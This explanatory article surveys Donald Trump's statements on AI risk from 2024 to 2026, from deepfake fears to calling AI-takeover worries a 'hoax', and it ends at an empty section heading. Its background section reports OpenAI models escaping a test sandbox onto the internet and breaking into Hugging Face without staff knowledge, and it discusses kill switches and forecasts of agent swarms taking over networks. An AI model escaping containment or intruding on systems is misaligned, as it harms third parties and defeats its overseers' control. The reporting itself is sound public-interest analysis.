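# Donald Trump's remarks on superintelligence and the dangers of AI, 2024–2026

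## Background: the record of his remarks and the events behind them

Donald Trump, president of the United States from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, has talked about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) both as a candidate and in office, and his statements are hard to reconcile. In February 2024 he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing there is, "because there's no real solution". The Hill headlined its report *Trump: AI 'maybe the most dangerous thing out there'*. In September 2026 he posted on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

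A person could hold both views at once, since the 2024 worry was largely about faked images and voices and the 2026 denial was about machines seizing power. But Trump put both in sweeping terms, calling the technology "most dangerous" and dismissing the people who fear it with the word "hoax". He may have changed his mind, or he may only ever have feared one use of AI and spoken as if he feared all of it. His words may also depend on who advised him last or on his audience. Choosing between these explanations requires asking which danger he has in mind each time and whose words he is using.

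### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Superintelligence, in technical use, is a machine far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The capitalised "Super Intelligence" is Trump's own name, from September 2026, for AI of every kind.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. It differs from misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants something bad, such as a forged video or a stolen password. Much of the confusion over Trump's remarks comes from treating loss of control and misuse as the same thing.

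### Where his words come from

Trump's unscripted answers are probably the best guide to what he has in mind, because he isn't reading from a prepared text. In the 2024 interview, for example, Bartiromo asked about a central bank digital currency, and Trump brought up AI on his own. But he talks loosely in interviews, and his answers depend on the question and on who else is there. Elon Musk, then a White House senior adviser, joined him for a February 2025 interview on Fox News, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Sean Hannity* (2025). In September 2026 Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. The call seems to have been unscripted, but the setting was hardly neutral. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes Trump talking over the speakerphone to thousands of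 executives, investors and founders.

Checking exactly what he said has become harder. In May 2025 the White House replaced the transcripts of his remarks on its website with videos, keeping only the text of his second inaugural address, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump transcripts removed from White House website*. Officials still transcribe the remarks privately, and they defend the change by saying that anyone can watch the recordings. But Stelter's analysis for CNN, *The curious case of Trump's disappearing media transcripts*, found the selection of videos noticeably incomplete.

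The official record was thin even before the removal. HuffPost's *'Most Transparent' White House In History Keeps Majority Of Trump's Remarks Secret* counted 29 published transcripts for the 146 public remarks of his first 100 days back in office, and a transcript for just one of six formal news conferences. Outside archives help fill the gap, including the American Presidency Project and Factbase, a service of the news outlet Roll Call whose transcripts Senate Democrats repost on their own site. The wording of an offhand remark about AI therefore often comes from a reporter's notes or a private transcript, which readers can check against video only if someone kept it.

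The wording of a prepared speech is certain, but its authorship is not, because speechwriters and policy staff draft such texts, usually without putting their names to them. A line about AI in a formal address is therefore good evidence of a position Trump was willing to voice, but weak evidence that he thought of it. When he departs from the text, his asides are better evidence of his own thinking than the prepared remarks around them.

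In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Worries about new models' hacking skills prompted the order. Although lawyers and advisers draft executive orders, his signature shows what he was willing to have the government do. The order does not contradict the "hoax" post three months later, since it dealt with national security and not with machines taking over, but it does show that he took some danger from AI seriously.

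Truth Social, the social network that Trump founded and where the "hoax" posts appeared, is the least clear source, and the volume of posts alone is a reason for caution. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) counted 2,249 posts in the first four months of 2026, just under 19 a day. Nearly a quarter reshared other people's social media material, and more than a fifth were news articles, opinion pieces or news videos. The Wall Street Journal's *The Late-Night Truth Social Storms That Offer a Window* reported at least 8,800 posts in his second term, posted "with the help of staff".

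Natalie Harp, a White House aide, prints out draft posts, many taken from pro-Trump accounts, and brings them to Trump. She then logs into his account and publishes the ones he has approved, according to the Journal's sources, as cited by IBTimes UK. The Daily Beast, drawing on the same reporting, says Harp does not show the drafts to the chief of staff's office, the communications team or national security officials, which has annoyed some of them. Trump also writes some posts himself and dictates others. Gizmodo points to a scene in the documentary *Art of the Surge* in which he speaks and Harp types while Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election, appears on television. Dan Scavino, an aide who ran his social media for years, has also typed posts, and Zeteo reports that advisers like Scavino ghostwrote some of the older ones.

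The Journal's sources say Trump approves everything that goes out under his name. That may generally be true, but he can approve things quickly. After an outcry over a racist video of Barack and Michelle Obama, the White House blamed a staff member for posting it "erroneously", and Trump told reporters he had watched only the beginning. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, nonetheless described the site to NPR as his "authentic voice", and other people treat it that way. A lawsuit filed in New York on August 12, 2026, and publicised by Rep. Liccardo's office, challenges a paid service that gives customers preferential access to the posts. Its argument depends on the posts being the president's public announcements. The defendants include Trump, Harp and Scavino.

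This suggests treating a post as something Trump endorsed, but being more cautious about assuming he wrote it. An original first-person post full of his capitals and grudges is better evidence than a reshared clip, although an aide who has typed for him for years could presumably imitate his style. Posts have an advantage over interviews because they aren't prompted by a reporter's question, but they are a poor guide to what will happen next. In April 2026 he inaccurately declared the Strait of Hormuz completely open, and NPR found that he had not followed through on all of his threats.

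Trump's private conversations reach the public only through other people. ABC News reported that he met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas in the week before the "hoax" posts. Its only source for this was a person who insisted on anonymity and stressed that Altman talks regularly with both parties. The meeting may help explain where Trump's ideas come from, but a report that two people met is not evidence of what either said, and an unnamed source close to one of them may care how the meeting looks.

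### People who recur

- David Sacks is Trump's adviser on AI and a co-host of the *All-In* podcast. He attributes much of the alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".
- Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and runs it. He considers the risks of AI overblown.
- Elon Musk runs SpaceX and its AI business, xAI, and worked in the White House in early 2025.
- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
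- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which he co-founded in 2021.
- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026.

### The events before September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with restricted internet access, using the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models used a great deal of computing power finding a way onto the open internet. They then identified Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and data, as a place that might help them solve the test problem, and broke in.

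The attack used a method that nobody had seen before. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed any of it and did not know about it for several days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and said publicly that an AI agent, software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision, had apparently acted alone. The following week, on July 21, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own.

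This was loss of control on a small scale. The models acted against their makers' wishes when nobody was in a position to stop them. But they were pursuing a good test result rather than power, hurt nobody, and did little economic damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, discusses misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and the coverage of the company's safeguards.

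People drew opposite lessons from the attack. Safety advocates saw it as the "warning shot" they had long expected, and worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safety limits users can sometimes remove. Perrigo estimates that those models are three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack. Nvidia, meanwhile, led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic was not among the signatories.

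The argument intensified again in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

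On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, for two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. Amodei writes that this has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei argues that a swarm of agents just as badly aligned but more capable could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

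That forecast is the weakest part of the case, since it extrapolates from one incident and a judgement about speed. The plan is more modest. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety promises independently. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel published in November, proposed principles for AI legislation.

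Musk and Altman, two of Anthropic's main rivals, agreed within hours. "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman wrote that competitive pressure on American companies did not justify recklessness, promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI, and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described the three as calling for a global slowdown, which is fair if "slowdown" is not taken to mean a stop.

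Basu reports that Sacks and the other *All-In* hosts had already suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop", timed for the election season and aimed at the growing threat from open-source AI. Established companies can profit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of doing so. The theory fits less well with what had happened over the summer. The attack on Hugging Face was real, and the company with the most to lose by admitting it confirmed that its own models were responsible.

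On Sunday, September 13, reporters at Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. The "hoax" posts followed on Monday.

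## The first danger he named: deepfakes and impersonation

When Trump called AI "so scary" in the Fox Business interview of February 2024, he cited a fake video advertisement in which he appeared to give a speech about a product he had never endorsed. "You can't even tell the difference," he told Bartiromo (The Washington Times, 2024). Such a video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made video, image or sound that passes for a real person.

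He stayed on that subject for the rest of the answer. He said that people can "change things around" and that even experts can't tell, and he called this a "tremendous problem in terms of security". By "no real solution" he probably meant that nobody has a reliable way to tell a fake from a genuine recording. He still thought something could be done, since he added that it had to be done "fast" and that "they" had better start working on it. He did not say who "they" were or what they should do.

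The month before, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary. The Hill reported Trump's answer alongside the general concern about faked media in an election year. Experts said that AI had copied Biden's voice in the robocall, which counts against Trump's claim about experts.

Trump's phrase "most dangerous" should also be discounted somewhat, since it may reflect how he talks more than how he ranks threats. He had just called the digital currency that Bartiromo asked about "very dangerous", because one day you might find no money in your account, so he needed a stronger phrase for AI.

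### The faked missile launch

Four months later, Trump told a similar story on *Impaulsive*, YouTuber and wrestler Logan Paul's podcast, in an episode released on June 13, 2024. He said he had seen a commercial of himself promoting a product and wondered, "Did I forget that I made that commercial?" Spectrum News 13 (2024) noted that he gave no further details of the ad. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump*, he said the voice was perfect and so were the lips, even to a lip reader. He called this "alarming". But he also called AI a "superpower", and he was so pleased with a speech it had rewritten for him that he predicted the speechwriting profession would end.

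He then described a much worse use of the same trick. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Logan Paul Tells Trump He's 'Become A Martyr' In Wide-Ranging Interview* includes a long version. A fake video shows the president of the United States announcing that 13 nuclear missiles are on their way to some country and will land in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. The country's leaders don't know the video is fake. Trump said he had asked Musk whether Russia or China could tell that it was not really him, and that Musk had answered "there is no way". The leaders could ask for a code to authenticate the announcement, but with 12 minutes left, "who the hell's going to check?" They might then launch a counterattack with real missiles.

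Trump's argument is better than his delivery suggests, because the harm a fake can do depends on whether it is exposed before the victim has to act. A faked advertisement can take quite a while to expose without doing much harm, because Trump can disown the product the next day. With a faked missile launch, a correction that arrives after 13 minutes is worthless. Even a perfect detector would not help if its results came too late or if the other government did not trust it.

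The weak point is the assumption that the leaders have only the video to go on. Nuclear powers watch for launches with satellites and radar, and if no sensor could see the 13 missiles, the leaders would have good reason to doubt the video. A president planning a surprise attack would also be unlikely to announce it with a countdown. Musk's answer, which we know only from Trump, seems to have been about the video alone.

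TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* reported that experts had warned that deepfakes could raise the threat of nuclear escalation for years to come, though it quoted no expert on the scenario. It also gave two precedents. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming missiles that did not exist, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the reports, chose to ignore them. In December 2016, a Pakistani minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, made a nuclear threat against Israel after believing a fake news story.

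Petrov's case is somewhat reassuring because he doubted an alarm from his own side's instruments, which should be more convincing than a video. It also shows that those instruments can be wrong. Asif's case is closer to what Trump had in mind, since a forgery that wasn't even a deepfake fooled a senior official. But Asif made a threat and did not launch anything. Trump's scenario is probably most worrying if the fake arrives during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and the radar picture is unclear.

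In the examples from both interviews, the AI does what its user wants. Someone decides to deceive a customer or a foreign government, picks Trump's face and writes his lines. This is misuse rather than loss of control, because the software has no aims of its own. Governments can respond to misuse by authenticating official messages, punishing forgers and making websites take down fakes, but these measures would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, because no person was directing that attack.

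TIME blurred this a little by presenting concern about AI's risks as shared by both parties and setting Trump's remarks beside Biden's executive order on AI and a bipartisan Senate plan. The comparison is fair on deepfakes, which Biden's order also dealt with. But Trump had not expressed a view on AI risk in general, so when he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax in 2026, he was not retracting anything he had told Bartiromo or Paul.

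### The Take It Down Act

On May 19, 2025, fifteen months after saying that something must be done fast, Trump signed a law against one kind of deepfake. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to distribute explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, punishable by up to three years in prison. Online platforms must also remove such images promptly on request. The bill was largely the cause of his wife, Melania. In The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Signing the Take It Down Act* (2025), he recalls telling her at the start that it sounded like "a tough one".

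Most of the speech was about women and girls, among them Elliston Berry, a teenager whose image a peer had turned into an explicit deepfake. Trump's apparent ad-libs were about himself. "I have them all the time," he said of deepfakes, and complained that nobody did anything about them. He joked that he had asked his attorney general, Pam Bondi, for help, but she was too busy and told him he would survive. He then added, more seriously, "But a lot of people don't survive." Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose son had killed himself after an online extortion scam, was in the audience.

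He had also presented himself as a victim in March, when he told Congress that he would use the bill "for myself too" because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. EFF, a digital-rights group, took the remark seriously. It warned that he and other powerful people would use the law to remove content about themselves, and called the bill overbroad, with essentially no safeguards. Trump's remark sounds like a joke, but EFF's objection applies either way, because anyone could abuse a takedown system without safeguards.

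The law does little about the dangers Trump described in 2024 because it covers only explicit images, not faked endorsements or faked announcements of war.

### Calling real pictures fake

If nobody can tell a fake recording from a genuine one, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". DW explains that the spread of manipulated media makes people sceptical in general, and that Trump benefits from this whether or not he means to.

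Trump had blamed AI for footage that was reportedly real even before he spoke to Bartiromo. The Lincoln Project, a political committee that moderate Republicans formed to oppose him, had run commercials showing his blunders, such as calling the California town of Paradise "Pleasure". Trump posted that the group was using AI to make him look bad. The Sun Journal reported that the incidents were real and that many independent observers had witnessed them.

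The best-known case followed a rally Kamala Harris held at Detroit's airport on August 7, 2024. Four days later, Trump posted that there had been "nobody at the plane" and that she had "A.I.'d" the crowd in a photograph. Czopek (2024), in *Donald Trump is wrong*, traced how the claim reached him. Blogs began questioning the pictures on August 8, accounts on X argued that reflections on the aircraft proved the tarmac was empty, and Trump shared a screenshot of a post by Chuck Callesto, a conservative commentator.

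Trump's claim about the photograph was easy to check. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris* (2024) reports that journalists who had travelled with Harris or stood on the tarmac documented the crowd. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the photograph through two models trained to recognise AI images. Neither found any sign of fakery, and the only changes Farid could see were simple adjustments to brightness or contrast, and perhaps sharpening. He also noted that many other pictures showed the same scene. Experts are therefore less helpless than Trump had told Bartiromo, at least when an event has thousands of witnesses.

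Trump may have believed what he posted. He had seen a fake of himself that he thought was perfect, and he was ready to believe that an opponent would use the same tools. It is hard to tell whether a mistake like this is sincere or convenient.

A year later he described the tactic himself. On September 2, 2025, a reporter in the Oval Office asked about a video of somebody throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, because the windows are sealed, bulletproof and weigh about 600 pounds each. Hours earlier, a White House official had implied that the video was real and showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Trump may not have known this, but he went on to say, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Senate Democrats, 2025, *Transcript*).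 A moment later he said he might have to do so himself.

ISPR's *Liar's dividend* (2025) quotes CNN's Brian Stelter, who called the episode "a scary preview" of a future in which people use deepfakes, and the fear of them, to deny reality. But Trump introduced the idea as one of the problems with AI, and the part about himself was at least half a joke. He again said he saw "so many phony things" and found it "a little bit scary", giving the example of a video that showed him growing from a baby into the man he is now. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that Trump's own Truth Social account had shared such a video on July 4.

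### The fakes on his own account

By October 2025, Tuquero had counted 36 posts using AI on that account since the inauguration. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three promoted his positions on issues. One video showed police dragging Barack Obama away in handcuffs, and another showed Trump dropping faeces on protesters from a jet.

Posting these does not strictly contradict what he told Bartiromo, because he was afraid of fakes that nobody can recognise, and the jet is obviously not news footage. Other posts are harder to excuse this way. In September 2025 his account shared a fake Fox News segment in which an AI-generated Trump promoted "medbeds", imaginary beds that a conspiracy theory claims can cure diseases. A fake Trump promoting a product is very nearly what he had complained about in February 2024, but this time his own account shared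 the video. He later deleted it.

Trump usually defends the pictures as jokes made by other people. When Catholics objected to an image of him dressed as the pope, he asked, "They can't take a joke?" He said somebody had done it in fun and suggested that AI might have produced it. Tech Policy Press' *Anointed by AI* objects that somebody still had to write the prompt, and that somebody posted the result on official White House channels.

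The posts became more frequent in 2026. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), a Financial Times analysis, found at least 75 AI-made posts that year, 57 of them in the first three weeks of May. It could not establish how many Trump had posted personally, but he defended some of them himself, including a picture of him as a Jesus-like figure, which he said showed him "as a doctor, making people better". Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told the paper that a realistic fake can change how people see someone even after they learn it is fake. If he is right, calling a post a joke does not undo its effect.

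### Whether the fear lasted

Trump's concern about deepfakes persisted, although it became less intense and more selective. His description went from "most dangerous thing" in 2024 to "a little bit scary" in 2025, but his alarm returned when an enemy was making the fakes. On March 15, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, he told reporters on Air Force One that "AI can be very dangerous, we have to be very careful with it". He said Iran was using it as a "disinformation weapon" and accused Western media, without evidence, of helping.

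Trump's general charge against Iran had a basis. Tuquero (2026) found that Iran had released AI-made imagery through state-affiliated channels and used fake social media accounts to spread favourable messages. Trump's specific examples were much weaker. Cai (2026), in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, checked three of them for Reuters. Trump said Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden boats apparently attacking two tankers. He also said that a rally of 250,000 people for Iran's new supreme leader never took place and that the pictures were "totally AI generated". Cai found no Western report with that figure, but many news organisations had run photographs of crowds in Tehran. Iranian state media had also claimed a successful attack on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Trump was right to deny it, though few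 Western outlets had repeated the claim.

The carrier had worried him for a moment. Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* reports that he had seen a video of the ship under attack and in flames, and had called his generals to ask about it. "Looks like it's on fire," he told them, and they answered that the video was fake. He had imagined a similar situation on Paul's podcast, in which a leader sees a false report of an attack. This time Trump was the leader, but he could ask people who knew where the ship was and what had happened to it, and he had no 13-minute deadline.

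## Loss of control: why he calls the fear a hoax

Every danger Trump described in 2024 and 2025 came from people, such as swindlers or foreign governments. The fear he called a hoax in September 2026 was of AI systems escaping human control. He seems to have said little about that fear before, so there is little evidence that he had changed his mind.

### Before September 2026

As a candidate, Trump came closest to voicing a fear of losing control of AI on Logan Paul's podcast in June 2024, when he mentioned "those people that say it takes over the human race", but he was reporting other people's opinion. The danger he himself described was a fake missile announcement, and Spectrum News 13 summed up his concern in the interview as "mostly deepfakes".

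He came a little closer in April 2026. Anthropic had said its new model, Mythos, was too powerful to release because of the risk to cybersecurity. Trump's officials then began using words like "safety" about AI for the first time, according to an NPR report carried by WLRN (2026). They worried that "bad actors" would use such a model to attack, for example, the banking system.

Maria Bartiromo raised this worry with Trump in an interview broadcast on April 15. According to the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026), she asked whether it would be a systemic threat if hackers broke into banks faster than the banks could respond. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," he answered. He said AI was mostly good, especially in medicine, but that "we have to be careful with it". According to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards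 in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026), he also conceded that AI could "probably" undermine confidence in the banks. Asked whether the government should have safeguards, such as a "kill switch", he said, "There should be."

Giella (2026) explains in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that a kill switch is a way to shut an AI system down after a glitch, or when a model acts independently in an unsafe or illegal way. This makes it partly a tool against loss of control, and safety advocates were pleased. The Future of Life Institute published *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) the next day. But Trump's three-word remark is little evidence of his view. He had not brought up the term himself, and the conversation was about people robbing banks. He may have meant only that the government should be able to stop criminals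 from using a dangerous tool.

### September 13 to 21, 2026

Reporters asked Trump about slowing or regulating the AI industry on September 13, while he was watching the Irish Open at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. But he said "a lot of negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He did not say who these forces were or which guardrails he had in mind.

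He also said that AI would be "more good than bad", which Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, presented as his reply to Amodei. His position on Sunday was fairly ordinary. He accepted that AI had some bad in it and that some rules were possible, but thought the worst predictions were exaggerated. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a similar position when he asked for "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", although by saying "run away" he conceded more about loss of control than Trump did.

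On Monday Trump's language became much harsher. AFP's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports six posts on Truth Social that day. In one he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. In another he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities" to wipe everyone out. He called this "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia and the "Global Warming Scam". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, adds Ukraine and Trump's two impeachments to the comparisons.

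In the posts, Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy, and called the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* took this as his answer to the momentum for new rules.

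The same day, Trump phoned Huang at the All-In Summit. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and then, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). He was less certain who was behind it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he said the backlash helped people who did not want AI to happen, who "could be political people" and "could also be China". Huang said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

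A week later, on September 21, Trump returned to the climate comparison in a long post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). He wrote that the people who had predicted death from global warming "are the people that are now saying that AI is going to kill us". He called this "more of a Hoax" than Russia, Ukraine or climate change. But he also wrote, "We will be careful", and said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI* (Leeman, 2026) reports that on September 29 he dismissed the fears again, this time as a Democratic hoax.

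### His argument

Trump never set out his case in one place, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. The people who say that AI will kill us said the same about climate change, and they were wrong.
2. No industry honestly asks for rules that would ruin it.
3. Only China gains if the United States slows down.
4. A strong and smart president is all the control that AI needs.

He concludes that the fear is a hoax. The four premises are mostly about who is issuing the warnings and what they stand to gain. None is about what AI systems can or cannot do. On that subject he flatly says that these things "won't happen" and that the robots "will not be taking over".

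He also treats two different groups as one. Amodei and Coxon fear machines that nobody can control, while most people who object to a data centre near their town are worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Those worries are enough to explain their objections without a conspiracy. Some of Trump's own supporters are among them. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* names Vivek Ramaswamy and Mike Rogers, Republican candidates in Ohio and Michigan, who both backed pausing data centre construction in their states.

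### The climate comparison

Trump's example of a failed warning is "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming". He was probably thinking of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, who said in January 2019 that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, and later made fun of people who took this literally. But Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Musk, not Ocasio-Cortez, set off the argument about AI in September 2026. Of those four, Musk fits the description best, because he left Trump's business advisory councils in 2017 over Trump's decision to pull out of the Paris climate agreement. Musk is an awkward example for Trump, though, because Trump later gave him a job in the White House.

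The premise is also wrong about the climate. Trump wrote that the planet "was cooling, not warming, and nobody was dead". In response, Raw Story cites a NASA page titled "Nope, Earth Isn't Cooling" and a Health Policy Watch estimate that extreme heat and other effects of climate change kill millions of people a year. TIME reported that Trump said in January 2020 that climate change was not a hoax and that he has gone back and forth since, so he may not be giving a settled judgement when he calls something a hoax.

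A more reasonable argument is that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so a listener might fairly demand a lot of evidence before believing the next prediction. But those failures are weak evidence about the danger. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures however large the danger was. And once someone offers evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, it has to be judged on its merits, even if that person was wrong about the climate.

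### Would an industry ask for rules that hurt it?

Trump's question about the history of business has answers. American aviation leaders pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed flying could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop producing the chemicals. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco.

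The companies in these cases had something to gain from regulation. The aviation leaders wanted customers to trust them. DuPont was working on substitutes that it could sell instead. Philip Morris had the largest share of the American cigarette market, and rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. If Trump's point is that one should look for a motive when a company asks for regulation, these cases support it.

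But Trump's argument was slightly different. He said that the regulation the AI companies wanted could bankrupt them, and took this as a sign that something was wrong. If the rules would ruin the companies, though, Amodei and Altman are arguing against their own financial interest, which is normally a reason to believe someone. Trump's argument also requires them to be dishonest, and it is hard to see what they would gain by lying to get rules that would ruin them. His side has a better case if the rules would help the companies by keeping out smaller competitors. Their motives would then be suspect, but Trump would be wrong about bankruptcy. This is close to what Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested, and it fits what Amodei actually proposed, since outside evaluators and a slower pace need not bankrupt anybody.

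Huang has suggested another motive, that fear increases demand. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before the phone call. Scribner reports that he was talking about alarm over cybersecurity, which brings customers to security firms. The same motive could apply to an AI company, since a frightening model is presumably also a powerful one. But the theory does not explain everything. On September 14, after the calls for a slowdown, American technology stocks fell because investors feared that companies would spend less, and Nvidia lost 3.4 per cent. Huang therefore had a reason to play the danger down. A possible motive is no more reason to dismiss Amodei's claims than Huang's, and both have to be judged on the evidence.

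### Does only China gain?

Trump had used this argument before. TIME notes that he tweeted in 2012 that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. In September 2026 he supported the new version by writing that Xi Jinping, China's president, had recently promised not to obstruct AI. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

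Chinese officials' statements that week do not fit the premise very well. The day before Trump's posts, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI was endangering China's national security and singled out Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. Chen feared that foreign powers would use AI against China, not that machines would take over. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence and complained of "fear-mongering", according to TechSpot. That is roughly Trump's own view. If the panic in America were useful to Beijing, one might expect the ministry to encourage it, though the government could privately welcome the panic while criticizing it in public.

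Trump has a stronger argument if he means only that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. That is a reason to avoid slowing down alone, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. The danger could be real even if China would gain from an American slowdown. Coxon answered that the two countries should slow down together, since Chinese developers were looking at the same problems. Trump would have to show that such a deal is impossible, or not worth having, before the Chinese threat counted against the people proposing it.

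### Is a strong president enough?

This premise seems inconsistent with the others. If AI needs a strong president to control it, the fear cannot be entirely made up. Trump implied as much when he claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He gave no details, but ABC News mentions that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

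The ban is the best evidence for Trump's view. It shows that an administration can take a powerful model out of use, at least for a while, when the company that owns it is known and obeys the law. A president may also act faster than Congress, which matters when the technology changes every few months. And voters can remove a president, which they can't do to the head of Anthropic.

But loss of control means, by definition, that giving orders no longer works. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days, and a president, however intelligent, would have known even less. The law enforcement that Trump promised on September 21 has a similar weakness. Prosecutors can charge a company or its executives after the damage, and that prospect may make companies more careful, but the threat of prison does not deter software. Law enforcement works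 best when a person has used AI to commit a crime, so Trump's promise to "rein things in" makes most sense if he was still thinking about misuse.

His premise would be stronger if the president had a means of controlling AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran worked on after the Hugging Face attack, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to shut them down. It would also authorise the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence to step in. All three report to the president. Even then, the arrangement would depend on the judgement of whoever was president, and Trump's argument is about one particular president, who will eventually leave office.

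### The better case against the fear

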